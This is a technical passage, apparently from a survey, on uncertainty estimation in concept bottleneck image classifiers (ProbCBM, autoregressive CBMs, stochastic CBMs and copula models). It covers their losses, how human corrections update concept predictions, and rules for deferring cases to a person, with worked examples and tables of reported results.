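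Kim and colleagues use two anchors because, with only z⁺, the model could represent "absent" by any position far from z⁺. Images without the concept would then get much larger variances than images with it, so the variance would mostly reflect absence. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) avoids anchors because they slow down inference and add settings to tune.

### Equal probabilities with different uncertainties

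A one-dimensional example shows how the two numbers can differ. The anchors are at −1 and +1, and a is 5, its value at the start of training. Between the anchors, the difference in distances is 2z, so a sample at z has probability s(10z). With a single coordinate, the geometric mean is the variance.

| Centre of distribution | Standard deviation | Concept probability | Concept uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
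| 0 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | over 0.999 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.998 | 1 |

The first two distributions both give a probability of 0.5 because half of each lies on either side of 0. In the narrow one, a typical sample at 0.1 has a probability of 0.73, so most samples are close to 0.5. In the wide one, a typical sample at 1 or −1 has a probability near 1 or 0, and only the average is 0.5. The narrow case may seem to represent dark grey legs in plain view, and the wide case legs behind grass.

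The distribution in the last row is as wide as the one in the second row, but nearly all of it lies closer to the "present" anchor. The variance measures spread in the units of the embedding space and doesn't depend on where the anchors are, so it shouldn't be read as doubt about the concept.

The wide distribution at 0 also resembles the earlier ensemble in which two predictors returned 0.95 and two returned 0.05. The ensemble's disagreement counted as epistemic uncertainty, but here all samples come from one trained network, which has learned how much spread to give each image. Oh and colleagues designed such distributions to capture aleatoric uncertainty, from causes such as occlusion and blur. For an infrared photograph unlike anything in training, the variance the network predicts is as arbitrary as the probability.

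### How training sets the variances

The training loss for the concept predictor is the binary cross-entropy of the concept probability plus λ times a second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a standard normal distribution. For one coordinate with mean μ and variance σ, the KL term is

½ (σ + μ² − 1 − ln σ)

which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and grows without limit as σ approaches 0. Without this term, the variances could collapse. If a concept is clearly present, any sample that falls near the wrong anchor raises the cross-entropy, so training would keep shrinking the cloud until it became a point.

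For a truly ambiguous concept, training favours the wide distribution over the narrow one only slightly, and almost entirely because of the KL term. Suppose half of the images like this one have the label "present". The cross-entropy is then lowest at a probability of 0.5. The narrow and wide distributions at 0 both give this probability, so both have a cross-entropy of 0.69. The KL term is 0 for the wide distribution and 1.81 for the narrow one. Kim and colleagues weight the KL term by λ = 0.00005, so the narrow distribution's loss is only 0.00009 higher, or about 0.0014 higher if all 16 coordinates are like this.

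The shared labels in CUB counteract this. If g recognises the crow in the grass from its head, a wide cloud for "black legs" centred on the positive anchor gives a probability of 0.84 and a cross-entropy of 0.18, while a narrow cloud at the same anchor gives a cross-entropy near zero. The KL term contributes far less than this difference, so a narrow cloud gives the lowest loss.

In practice, g does not always infer the hidden part so completely. Kim and colleagues show two CUB photographs in which the legs are not visible, and the sampled embeddings for "buff legs" form a large cloud between the anchors. Their second real dataset, AwA2, has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animals, again with one set of concept labels per class. In one image, a deer without visible horns or spots gets a high uncertainty for both concepts. Kim and colleagues chose these examples, however. *Do Concept Bottleneck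 Models Respect Localities?* (2024) tests whether models predict a concept from the relevant part of the input, and found that problems of this kind persist in newer designs, including ProbCBM.

### From concepts to the label

The label predictor takes the sampled embeddings as input instead of the concept probabilities. On CUB, it joins the 16-number samples for 112 concepts into a vector z of 1,792 numbers, which a linear layer maps to a class embedding h = Wᵀz + b with 128 entries. Each class j has a learned anchor r_j in the same space as h, and the probability of the class is proportional to exp(−d‖h − r_j‖), where d is another learned positive number. The model again averages over the samples.

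Kim and colleagues use sequential training. While training the label predictor, they give each sampled concept embedding a 50% chance of being replaced by the anchor for the concept's true value. This reduces the influence of mispredicted concepts on the label predictor and prepares it for interventions, which insert the same anchors. Replacing every sample would amount to independent training. The replacement rate made little difference to accuracy, except at 100%.

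ProbCBM represents each concept with sixteen numbers, which leaves more room for leakage than a single probability does. Saralajew and colleagues found leakage in concept embedding models (CEMs), which also give each concept a vector but train it jointly with the label. They could not reconstruct the CEMs' predictions from the concept scores, because the embeddings held class information that the scores lacked. ProbCBM's embeddings are trained only on concept labels, which should reduce leakage, but Kim and colleagues still list it among the model's limitations.

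The label uncertainty follows from the linear layer. ProbCBM treats the concept clouds as independent, so the covariance of z is a diagonal matrix Σ that contains all 1,792 variances. The constant b shifts h without changing its spread, and therefore

Cov(h) = E[(h − E h)(h − E h)ᵀ] = Wᵀ E[(z − μ)(z − μ)ᵀ] W = WᵀΣW.

The label uncertainty is the determinant of WᵀΣW, whose entry in row i and column j is the sum of W_mi W_mj σ_m over all coordinates m. A concept with small weights contributes little to this sum, whereas the prototype distance counts every concept equally. Because Σ is diagonal, it cannot represent correlated uncertainty, such as when deep shade makes five plumage colours uncertain together. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) represents this with a full covariance between concepts.

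### What the determinant leaves out

The expression WᵀΣW contains neither the mean μ nor any class anchor, so its determinant does not depend on how close h is to a boundary between classes. American crows and fish crows, for example, look almost alike. In a sharp photograph of either, every concept can have a tiny variance, which makes the determinant small. But if h lies halfway between the two class anchors, the model gives each species a probability of about 0.5. A system that used only the determinant to decide when to defer would name a species and be wrong about half the time.

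The system can also make the opposite mistake and defer a case it could have answered. A blurred photo of a bird can have a large cloud of sampled embeddings that still lies entirely on one species' side of every boundary.

A determinant also multiplies the spread in different directions, so a small spread in one can offset a large spread in another. Variances of 0.1 and 0.1 have the same product, 0.01, as variances of 100 and 0.0001, but if two species differ along the first direction, the second cloud leaves far more doubt between them. With 128 dimensions, a 10% rise in every concept variance multiplies the determinant by 1.1¹²⁸, or about 200,000. The determinant can still rank photographs, but its value means little by itself.

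### Accuracy with and without sampling

Kim and colleagues compared ProbCBM with a standard CBM and a CEM, using the same type of image network for all three. On AwA2, they kept the 45 of 85 concepts that are visible in images. In the table, "no distributions" is a version of ProbCBM that maps each concept to a point, and "no sampling" is the full model using the mean of each distribution at prediction time.

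| Dataset and image size | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 224 × 224 | CBM | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| | ProbCBM | 94.9% | 68.0% |
| | ProbCBM, no distributions | 95.0% | 67.7% |
| | ProbCBM, no sampling | 94.9% | 67.9% |
| CUB, 299 × 299 | CBM | 95.6% | 70.8% |
| | CEM | 95.4% | 75.9% |
| | ProbCBM | 95.6% | 71.8% |
| AwA2 | CBM | 97.5% | 87.7% |
| | ProbCBM | 97.5% | 88.0% |
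| | ProbCBM, no distributions | 97.5% | 88.0% |
| | ProbCBM, no sampling | 97.5% | 88.0% |

ProbCBM adds an uncertainty score without losing accuracy. It is up to one percentage point more accurate than the CBM, but most of that gain comes from the embeddings and anchor points, since the version without distributions is almost as accurate.

Accuracy is nearly the same with and without sampling, so a single pass through the network can give the label and both uncertainty scores. The probabilities can still differ. In the third row of the one-dimensional example, the centre at 0.3 has a probability of s(3) = 0.95, while averaging over the wide distribution gives 0.62. Both are above 0.5, so concept accuracy is unaffected. But a system that defers when a probability is too close to 0.5 would ask about this concept if it sampled and accept the prediction if it didn't. Such a system should sample,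 or at least set its threshold using the same inference method it will use later.

### The occlusion test

To test whether the uncertainty rises when evidence is missing, Kim and colleagues covered a patch of 64 × 64 pixels at the centre of each image and counted how often the uncertainty increased. CUB images are 299 × 299 pixels, so the patch hides less than 5% of the picture, but it often covers part of the bird. They compared ProbCBM with the CBM, the CEM and a CBM with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during prediction and averages over 50 runs.

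ProbCBM's concept and label uncertainty each rose for a larger share of images than any other method's. MC dropout did better than the plain CBM but worse than ProbCBM, and the CEM's results differed sharply from ProbCBM's. ProbCBM also did better on AwA2. Larger patches and stronger colour shifts raised uncertainty more. ProbCBM detected the patches less well when its embeddings had only four dimensions.

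The comparison changes both the model and the uncertainty measure, because Kim and colleagues used the variance for ProbCBM and the entropy of the predicted probabilities for the other models. Showing whether the variance adds anything would also need the entropy of ProbCBM's own probabilities. The test also treats a tiny increase in uncertainty the same as a large one, and it counts an increase for the beak as a success even if the patch covers only the belly.

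In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues tested whether uncertainty rises for the concept that is obscured. They built images from four handwritten digits, treated each digit as a concept, and covered the upper half of one digit. In their examples, uncertainty rose significantly for the covered digit. Each image has its own concept labels, which avoids the problem with shared labels, but the dataset is much easier than CUB, with 99.8% concept accuracy.

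### Does the uncertainty track errors?

To be useful for deferral, uncertainty must track accuracy as well as respond to a grey patch. Kim and colleagues sorted the CUB test data by uncertainty, divided it into ten equal-sized groups, and measured accuracy in each. Groups with higher uncertainty had lower concept and label accuracy. They also report the same analysis for AwA2.

This evidence is relevant to deferral because a system that defers the most uncertain groups first would raise its selective accuracy. It does not show whether the variance ranks errors better than the model's own probabilities do. The shared labels also distort the test for concepts, because high uncertainty about a crow's hidden legs looks like a false alarm if g guesses "black", which matches the shared label.

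Mukherjee and colleagues provide a direct comparison, but on text. They measured the Spearman rank correlation between each model's uncertainty and whether its label was wrong. Even a perfect ordering scores below 1, because a prediction is either right or wrong. The maximum for an error rate e is √(3e(1 − e)), and the last column gives this limit for ProbCBM, calculated from its published accuracy.

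| Dataset | Standard CBM | ProbCBM | Ensemble of CBMs | Limit for ProbCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 0.121 | 0.156 | 0.189 | 0.79 |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.86 |
| HateXplain (toxicity) | 0.145 | 0.171 | 0.184 | 0.76 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.238 | 0.252 | 0.274 | 0.51 |

ProbCBM improves slightly on the standard CBM on all four datasets, but the ensemble does better on each. On restaurant reviews, ProbCBM's correlation is about a fifth of what a perfect ordering would achieve. Mukherjee and colleagues' own method uses credal sets (ranges of probabilities) and starts from the disagreement within an ensemble.

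### Correcting the most uncertain concepts first

An intervention in ProbCBM replaces a concept's samples with the anchor for its true value, which also sets the concept's variance to zero. Kim and colleagues corrected related concepts together, in 28 groups on CUB and 15 on AwA2, starting with the group that contained the most uncertain concept. On CUB, accuracy rose faster with this order than with a random one, and label uncertainty fell as they corrected more groups. In one example, correcting the wing pattern was enough to get the species right.

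Correcting all the wrong concepts eventually raised label accuracy to 100%. This is less impressive than it sounds on CUB, because all images of a species share the same "true" concept values, so a complete set of them nearly describes the species. A birder correcting concepts from the image would help less when a part such as the legs is hidden.

Random order is a weak baseline. A fairer comparison would ask first about concepts with a probability near 0.5, which requires no variances. Part of the benefit may come from training with substituted anchors, which makes the label predictor respond more to corrections, whatever their order.

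The measured label uncertainty can fall to zero while the label is still in doubt. Once a human has confirmed all but seven concepts, at most 7 × 16 = 112 variances are above zero. The 128 × 128 matrix WᵀΣW then has rank at most 112, so its determinant is exactly zero, even if the remaining seven concepts are all hidden and decide between two species. A system that keeps asking a human to confirm concepts until the determinant is small enough can therefore stop too early.

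### Conflicting results from a 2025 study

*Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) summarises the evidence on ProbCBM favourably, reporting that the model's concept uncertainty rises when relevant parts are obscured, goes with lower accuracy, and helps to choose interventions. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues reached a different conclusion on the first point in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, where they used ProbCBM as a baseline for testing a new CBM training loss that updates the model only where a sampled concept value differs from the label.

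On a random selection of CUB test images, ProbCBM often had low uncertainty for concepts that were hard to see. In one photograph labelled "grey legs", a standard CBM gave that concept a probability of 0.50, while ProbCBM gave it 0.00 with an uncertainty of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a multi-coloured tail in another photograph, also labelled as present, ProbCBM's probability and uncertainty were both 0.00. A deferral rule based on either ProbCBM's probability or its uncertainty would have missed both errors.

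Penaloza and colleagues then placed blocks of three sizes at random positions on the CUB training images and measured how uncertainty changed for concepts that the model had predicted correctly. The uncertainty of both a standard CBM and their own model, measured as ĉ(1 − ĉ), rose fairly consistently. ProbCBM's uncertainty hardly responded to the blocks and seemed to fluctuate at random. Kim and colleagues found nearly the reverse in their occlusion experiment, where ProbCBM did better than the standard CBM.

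The way they scaled the scores might explain some of this. They describe ProbCBM's uncertainty as the product of the variances, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, whereas Kim and colleagues use the geometric mean. If the most uncertain image has a variance of 1 in all 16 coordinates and another has 0.8 in all of them, the geometric mean for the second image is 0.8, but the product is 0.8¹⁶, or about 0.03. Most images could then appear almost certain because the product is much larger for a few others.

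The published examples do not fit this explanation well, however. Of the 27 ProbCBM scores shown for nine photographs, 17 are above 0.5 and only four are below 0.1. For each photograph, Penaloza and colleagues show the concept that ProbCBM was most uncertain about, but oddly, another displayed concept usually has a higher ProbCBM score. In one case, the supposed maximum is 0.56 for a perching shape, but grey upperparts score 0.64. They may have rescaled each concept separately after choosing the maximum, in which case scores for different concepts are not comparable.

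Rescaling also cannot explain the result with the blocks, provided the scale stayed the same before and after. The geometric mean rises whenever the product does, so the share of increases is the same for both. The differences between the experiments seem more important. Kim and colleagues always covered the centre of the image, where the bird usually is, and counted images. A randomly placed block can miss the bird, and a count over single concepts includes many that the block does not cover. These differences would not explain why the standard CBM responded more than ProbCBM to the same blocks.

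The training also differed. Penaloza and colleagues used a larger image network and trained ProbCBM jointly for their main comparisons, which lets the label loss influence the variances. They tuned the learning rate and the weight on the concept loss, but kept the original values for settings specific to ProbCBM. Settling the matter would require running both occlusion tests on the same trained model. Until then, ProbCBM's response to hidden evidence looks sensitive to how it is trained and tested, and users should check it on their own models.

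In the same study, some of ProbCBM's scores, including its concept AUC on CUB, fell by half when 10% to 40% of the training concept labels were flipped at random. AUC measures how well a score separates "present" from "absent", and 0.5 is guessing, so a drop by half from above 0.9 leaves the model close to guessing. Kim and colleagues had expected the uncertainty to make the model less dependent on correct labels. When concepts were corrected by intervention, the CBM with the new loss did better than ProbCBM on CUB, but on AwA2 ProbCBM overtook it after about eight corrections.

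### Deferring with a probability and a variance

Concept uncertainty is best used to decide which concept to ask a human about, by picking the one whose uncertainty is unusually high compared with other images for the same concept. Each concept has its own embedding space and its own distance between anchors, so a variance of 0.2 may be large for leg colour and ordinary for beak shape. One can convert each score into a percentile on held-out images before comparing concepts.

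This rule should use the probability as well as the variance. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes the usual form of abstention, in which a model gives no answer when its predicted probability lies between τ and 1 − τ for a threshold τ. Samples clustered tightly halfway between the anchors give a probability in this range, although their variance is low. When the probability is in this range, high variance probably means that evidence is missing, and another photograph may supply it. Low variance may mean that the concept is visible but borderline, in which case another photograph would probably not help. This interpretation is tentative because training separates the two cases only weakly.

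A system should defer on the label if the highest class probability is too low, as with the bird midway between two crow species, or if the determinant is too high, as with the bird that has many hidden parts. Neither threshold comes with a guarantee like that of conformal prediction, so both have to be set on held-out data. The determinant is worth keeping only if adding it gives higher selective accuracy than the class probability alone at the same answer rate.

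A human also has to correct more concepts in ProbCBM than in some other models, because ProbCBM does not use reliable concepts to correct unreliable ones. Confirming that a crow has black wings can change the predicted species, but not the prediction for its legs. In *ReCBM*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced growing shares of concept predictions with 0.5 and averaged concept accuracy over all shares and three datasets. ProbCBM reached 64.7%, almost the same as an independently trained CBM at 64.5%, while their own model, which infers missing concepts from related ones, reached 86.6%.

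None of these rules reliably detects unfamiliar inputs such as the infrared photograph. Comparing several models is a better starting point for those inputs. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested this on the beaver class of AwA2, using a group of accurate but different CBMs. Compared with baselines that included sampling from a single model, the group gave predictions for more images, was more accurate on the images it predicted, and needed human input on fewer concepts.

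## Joint distributions over correlated concepts

ProbCBM treats the concepts in a photograph as independent, but concept errors tend to occur together. The independent CBM of Koh and colleagues got 3.4% of concepts wrong on CUB. If those errors were independent, only about 2% of photographs would have all 112 concepts right. Havasi and colleagues retrained the model and found that 48% did. This is partly because some photographs are easier than others. But deep shade or a confusion between two species can also make a whole group of concepts doubtful at once, so one answer from a human should help with the rest of the group. A model can use this only if it predicts a joint distribution, which gives a probability to each combination of concepts.

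### Predicting concepts one after another

Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal with either fur or scales. A model that predicts the two concepts independently returns 0.5 for each, so it gives an animal with both a probability of 0.25. The autoregressive CBM of Havasi and colleagues avoids this by predicting the concepts in a fixed order, each from the photograph and all earlier concepts. It might return 0.5 for "fur", and then 0.01 for "scales" if it sampled "fur" as present and 0.9 if it sampled "fur" as absent.

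If a human confirms a concept late in the order, the model also has to revise its predictions for earlier concepts. It approximates Bayes' rule by drawing 200 concept vectors with the confirmed value fixed and weighting each by the probability of that value given the earlier concepts in the vector. When someone confirms scales, the draws with fur get a weight of 0.01 and those without get 0.9, so the probability of fur falls from 0.5 to about 0.01.

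On CUB, the autoregressive model predicted all 112 concepts correctly for 81.4% of photographs, against 68.0% for a hard CBM that predicts them independently. Its label accuracy was almost the same, at 81.7%, which suggests that the model had mostly learned which concepts make up each species. But it has to sample the concepts one by one, and in later tests prediction took 15 times as long as with a hard CBM.

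### A Gaussian over the logits

In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues describe the dependencies with a covariance matrix instead. Their model, SCBM, predicts a Gaussian distribution over the logits of all concepts:

η ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x))

The mean μ has one entry per concept, and the off-diagonal entries of Σ show which logits tend to be high or low together. For each sampled η, concept i is present with probability s(η_i), where s is the sigmoid function. The concepts are independent given η, but dependent given only the photograph.

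The model learns the distribution by maximising the probability of the true concept vector. No exact formula exists for this probability, so the model draws M = 100 samples, multiplies the concept probabilities within each sample, and then averages the products. The order of these steps is what captures the dependence. Suppose two samples give the concepts "black wings" and "black tail" these probabilities:

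| | Black wings | Black tail | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Sample 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

An independent model with the same averages would assign a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to both concepts being present. If wings and tail usually match in the training data, the correlated distribution has the lower loss.

To predict the label, SCBM draws a 0 or 1 for each concept from every sampled η and averages the label predictor's output over the draws. Gradients cannot pass through a random draw, so training uses a smooth substitute, the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax estimator. Because the label predictor receives only zeros and ones, the decimals of a concept score cannot carry extra information about the species. But training is joint, so the label loss can still influence the scores.

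A third term in the loss penalises the off-diagonal entries of the precision matrix, which is the inverse of Σ. An entry is zero when its two logits have no direct link, meaning they are uncorrelated given all the others. For example, if wing colour and tail colour each have a correlation of 0.8 with the bird's main colour and are otherwise unconnected, their correlation with each other is 0.64, but their entry in the precision matrix is zero. The penalty therefore favours a few direct links over many weak ones. Without it, the model overfitted slightly.

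The covariance matrix can be different for each photograph (amortized, in Vandenhirtz and colleagues' terms) or the same for all of them (global). A global matrix can be plotted as a summary of the dataset. With an amortized matrix, plumage colours can be correlated in a shaded photograph and uncorrelated in a sharp one. The matrix has 6,328 distinct entries for 112 concepts and nearly 400,000 for 892.

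The entries of Σ(x) describe how uncertainties about different concepts are related within a single photograph. Black wings and black legs may often occur together across CUB, but if the concept predictor identifies both confidently in a photograph, the means already reflect this and little uncertainty remains for the covariance to describe.

### How one answer updates the other concepts

Take two logits, for black wings and black legs, with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. We can write the second as

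η₂ = 0.8 η₁ + e

where e is independent of η₁ and has variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. This gives η₂ a variance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with η₁, as required. If a human confirms black wings and the system sets η₁ to 2, then η₂ has mean 1.6 and variance 0.36. The probability of black legs rises from 0.50 to about 0.82, although nobody has looked at the legs.

For any set S of answered concepts and the remaining concepts R, the same reasoning gives

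new mean = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S)

new covariance = Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR

where η′_S holds the logits assigned to the answers. The answer itself appears only in the formula for the mean. The variance of the leg logit falls to 0.36 whether the human says that the wings are black or that they are not, and whether or not the answer was expected.

This update is stronger than the one Bayes' rule gives for the same model. SCBM raises the probability of black legs to 0.82 because it treats a human's report that the concept is present as if it showed that the concept's logit is 2. Other logits could also lead to that report. A logit of 0, for example, produces a present concept half the time. If we weight the possible logits by how probable they make the human's answer, as the autoregressive model does, the probability of black legs rises only to about 0.57.

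### How far to move a logit

The size of the update depends on the logit used for "yes". Koh and colleagues use the 95th percentile of the logit over the training data, which can make the update too large or move it in the wrong direction. If that percentile is 3 and the model has already predicted 3.5 for black wings, confirming them lowers their logit by 0.5 and makes black legs less probable. If the model has predicted −4, confirming them raises the logit by 7, and the prediction for the legs may no longer depend much on the photograph.

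Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead choose the logits that make the human's answers most probable, subject to two constraints. Each logit must move in the direction of its answer, and together they must stay within a 99% confidence region around the predicted means:

(η′_S − μ_S)ᵀ Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S) ≤ χ²

Here χ² is the 99% point of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per answer. For a single answer it is 6.63, so the logit can move by at most √6.63 = 2.58 standard deviations. In our example, η₁ moves to 2.58 and η₂ to 0.8 × 2.58 = 2.06, which makes the probability of black legs about 0.87.

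With two answers, the limit is 9.21. If the human says that both concepts are present, which fits their correlation of 0.8, each logit can move by 2.88. If the human says that one is present and the other absent, which contradicts the correlation, each can move by only 0.96. Answers that contradict the correlation therefore have less influence on the remaining concepts. The label predictor still receives the answers as exact zeros and ones.

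When a person answers for only one concept, the rule always picks a logit at the edge of the confidence region, because a higher logit always makes "present" more probable. Confirming that a concept is present therefore moves its neighbours equally far whether the model gave it 0.97 or 0.03, if the correlations and the neighbours' variances are the same. Under Bayes' rule, confirming the concept at 0.97 would move them much less. The confidence region prevents extreme shifts, but it does not make the updated probabilities calibrated.

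In tests on CUB, the rule worked better than the percentiles, though the percentiles also worked. The exact confidence level made little difference.

### Accuracy, calibration and corrections

Vandenhirtz and colleagues compared both versions of SCBM with a hard CBM, a CEM and the autoregressive CBM. The synthetic dataset has 100 concepts with a fixed, known covariance. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals. The language model GPT-3 wrote 143 concepts for this dataset, and the image–text model CLIP labelled the concepts in each photograph. The values are averages over ten training runs.

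| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Hard CBM | 61.4% | 58.4% | 22.4% |
| | CEM | 61.4% | 58.0% | 23.6% |
| | Autoregressive | 62.2% | 59.6% | 13.5% |
| | SCBM, global | 61.6% | 58.4% | 20.1% |
| | SCBM, amortized | 62.4% | 59.0% | 15.6% |
| CUB | Hard CBM | 95.0% | 67.7% | 2.4% |
| | CEM | 95.1% | 69.6% | 3.3% |
| | Autoregressive | 95.3% | 69.2% | 2.7% |
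| | SCBM, global | 95.0% | 68.2% | 2.3% |
| | SCBM, amortized | 95.2% | 69.9% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hard CBM | 85.5% | 69.7% | 4.9% |
| | CEM | 85.1% | 72.2% | 7.1% |
| | Autoregressive | 85.3% | 68.9% | 6.1% |
| | SCBM, global | 85.9% | 70.7% | 2.9% |
| | SCBM, amortized | 86.0% | 71.7% | 2.2% |

Accuracy is similar for all five models, so modeling the covariance does not reduce accuracy before anyone intervenes. The amortized SCBM has the best calibration on both image datasets. On the synthetic data, the autoregressive model is better calibrated than the amortized SCBM, but all the models are badly calibrated.

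The improved calibration may come from the variances rather than the correlations. A Gaussian gives each logit its own variance, and averaging over the Gaussian pulls confident probabilities towards 0.5, as sampling does in ProbCBM. The comparison does not include a model with variances but no correlations, which might have the same ECE. The figures also describe the probabilities before any correction, not the updated ones that a system would use after a human has answered.

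SCBM's clearest advantage is how much it improves when a person corrects its concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues corrected concepts one at a time, starting with the one whose probability was closest to 0.5. Concept accuracy rose much faster for SCBM than for the other models on all three datasets. Label accuracy also rose faster, especially over the first few corrections, which matter most when a person's time is limited. The autoregressive model beat the hard CBM but matched SCBM only when nearly all concepts had been corrected. SCBM did slightly better with a global covariance on the synthetic data, where the true covariance is fixed, and better with an amortized covariance on photographs.

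CUB is an easy test for this ability. Images of the same species share concept labels, so any answer that determines the species also determines every other concept. Concepts visible in real photographs are less tightly linked. CIFAR-10 has concept labels for each image, but they come from CLIP. When concepts were corrected in random order on CIFAR-10, the first corrections improved SCBM's concept predictions but not its class predictions.

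### Adding correlations to a finished model

SCBM requires training a new model. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) instead freezes an existing CBM, uses its logits as the means, and trains only a small module that predicts the covariance. They also tried a second training scheme, which fixes a random set of concepts to their true values at each step and computes the loss after the update. Their results on CUB, with a global covariance, include accuracy averaged over increasing numbers of corrections, where 1 would mean perfect accuracy throughout.

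| Model | Label accuracy | Label curve | Concept curve | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 67.4% | 0.955 | 0.983 | 2.0 hours |
| SCBM | 65.5% | 0.967 | 0.987 | 2.3 hours |
| Post-hoc | 68.4% | 0.968 | 0.986 | 0.2 hours |
| Post-hoc, trained with corrections | 68.2% | 0.970 | 0.987 | 3.9 hours |

Twelve minutes of extra training thus gave about the same benefit over the whole curve as training an SCBM from scratch, although the full SCBM did better than the post-hoc version for the first few corrections. The differences between the curves look small partly because all models approach 100% accuracy when most concepts are correct.

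Switching the module off restores the original model's predictions exactly. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that this would help in medicine, where a regulator may have approved the original CBM. A hospital could then use the covariance only after a doctor has corrected a concept. The evidence so far comes from one dataset.

### Incomplete concept lists

Correlations between the named concepts cannot add information that none of those concepts contains. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds 20 unnamed, learned variables to the Gaussian over the concepts. When a person confirms a concept, the model also updates the unnamed variables that correlate with it. In earlier models with unnamed variables, correcting a concept usually left those variables unchanged, so the old evidence in them could outweigh the person's answer.

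The gain is large when many concepts are missing. The table shows label accuracy without corrections, and the last row is for a linear classifier that takes the true concepts as input.

| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| SCBM | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| CEM | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
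| Residual SCBM | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| True concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

With nine concepts on AwA2, the residual model is more accurate than a classifier given the true values of those concepts, so it must get much of its evidence from the unnamed variables. To keep the model from ignoring the concepts altogether, Marcou and colleagues add a loss on the label prediction made after all concepts are set to their true values. In a test with 500 unnamed variables on the reduced version of CUB, correcting concepts hardly changed label accuracy without this loss, but with it, corrections raised accuracy almost as much as they did with 20 unnamed variables.

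In a model with unnamed variables, concept uncertainty accounts for less of the uncertainty about the label. A human cannot answer questions about those variables, so if the doubt about the label comes from them, the system should hand over the whole case.

The study also shows that correct answers can make predictions for other concepts worse. On both versions of AwA2, the residual model's concept AUC fell slightly after the first corrections before recovering, and SCBM's did too on the full version. Both models used the percentile rule, so some confirmations may have moved the logits in the wrong direction, as in the example with 3.5 and 3. Poorly estimated correlations could have the same effect. Marcou and colleagues do not determine the cause.

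### Dependencies that a single Gaussian cannot express

A covariance matrix has one number per pair of concepts and produces linear updates, so it can't represent several common kinds of dependency.

Implications work in one direction. A bird with spotted wings has patterned wings, but a bird without spots may still have a pattern, such as stripes. In a Gaussian, however, if a "yes" to spots raises the logit for a pattern by 1.6, a "no" from the same starting point lowers it by 1.6 when it shifts the spots logit equally far in the opposite direction.

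Mutual exclusion among many options is also difficult to represent. Suppose a wing's main colour can be only one of ten. Confirming black should rule out the other nine, but if ten variables are all equally correlated with each other, that correlation cannot be below −1/9, or their sum would have negative variance. Even at −1/9, confirming black under the 99% rule lowers the variable for each other colour by only 0.29 standard deviations.

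A Gaussian models dependence between concepts only through pairwise correlations, so it can miss rules involving three concepts. For example, if two concepts are independent coin flips and a third is present exactly when one of them is present but not both, every pairwise correlation is zero. A Gaussian also has only one peak, so it cannot represent three complete species profiles with no probability between them, which requires several separate peaks.

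These limits matter less when the photograph is clear, because the means can follow any pattern the network detects. They apply to the remaining uncertainty and to what the model infers from an answer. The autoregressive model can in principle represent all of these dependencies, but SCBM's linear form has fewer ways to overfit.

### Separating each concept's uncertainty from the correlations

Qiu, Yue and colleagues argue in *Evidential Copula Concept Embedding Models* (ICML 2026) that existing models mix up a concept's own uncertainty with its correlations. Their model represents each concept with a Beta distribution over its probability. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) both have a mean of 0.5, but the first is flat between 0 and 1, as if the model had almost no evidence, while the second is concentrated near 0.5.

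A Gaussian copula then combines the concepts' Beta distributions into a joint distribution. It draws correlated standard normal values, one per concept, converts each to its percentile, and takes the value at that percentile of the concept's Beta distribution. Changing the correlations doesn't change the individual Beta distributions.

The earlier update gives the second normal value mean 1.6 and variance 0.36. This moves a concept with Beta(1, 1) from 0.5 to about 0.91, but one with Beta(50, 50) only to about 0.58. The same correlation has less effect when there is more evidence about the concept itself. This is useful because the prediction for the legs should follow the wings when the legs are hidden, but not when they are dark grey and in plain view. That requires the network to learn suitable Beta distributions, which the shared labels in CUB make difficult.

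In a bird example from Qiu and colleagues, modelling the dependencies between concepts raises one concept's probability from 0.44 to 0.84. Their copula model's lead over the autoregressive CBM grew as concepts became sparse, from about 3% to 57% on CUB and from just under 3% to 32% on AwA2. The 57% lead is probably due as much to the autoregressive model failing badly as to the copula working well. The copula is still Gaussian, so it has the same difficulty with mutual exclusion among many options and with rules involving three concepts.

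### Letting uncertainty decide which concepts may correct others

ReCBM, by Sui and colleagues, uses relations between concepts to correct concept predictions before any human is involved. The model estimates a probability and an uncertainty for each concept from a Beta distribution. It then corrects the predictions using three learned matrices, one each for co-occurrence, implication and exclusion between concepts. A source gate reduces the influence of concepts that are uncertain or conflict with reliable neighbours. A receiver gate allows larger changes to concepts that are uncertain or conflict with strong evidence. An anchor preserves confident predictions when the relations offer little evidence about them.

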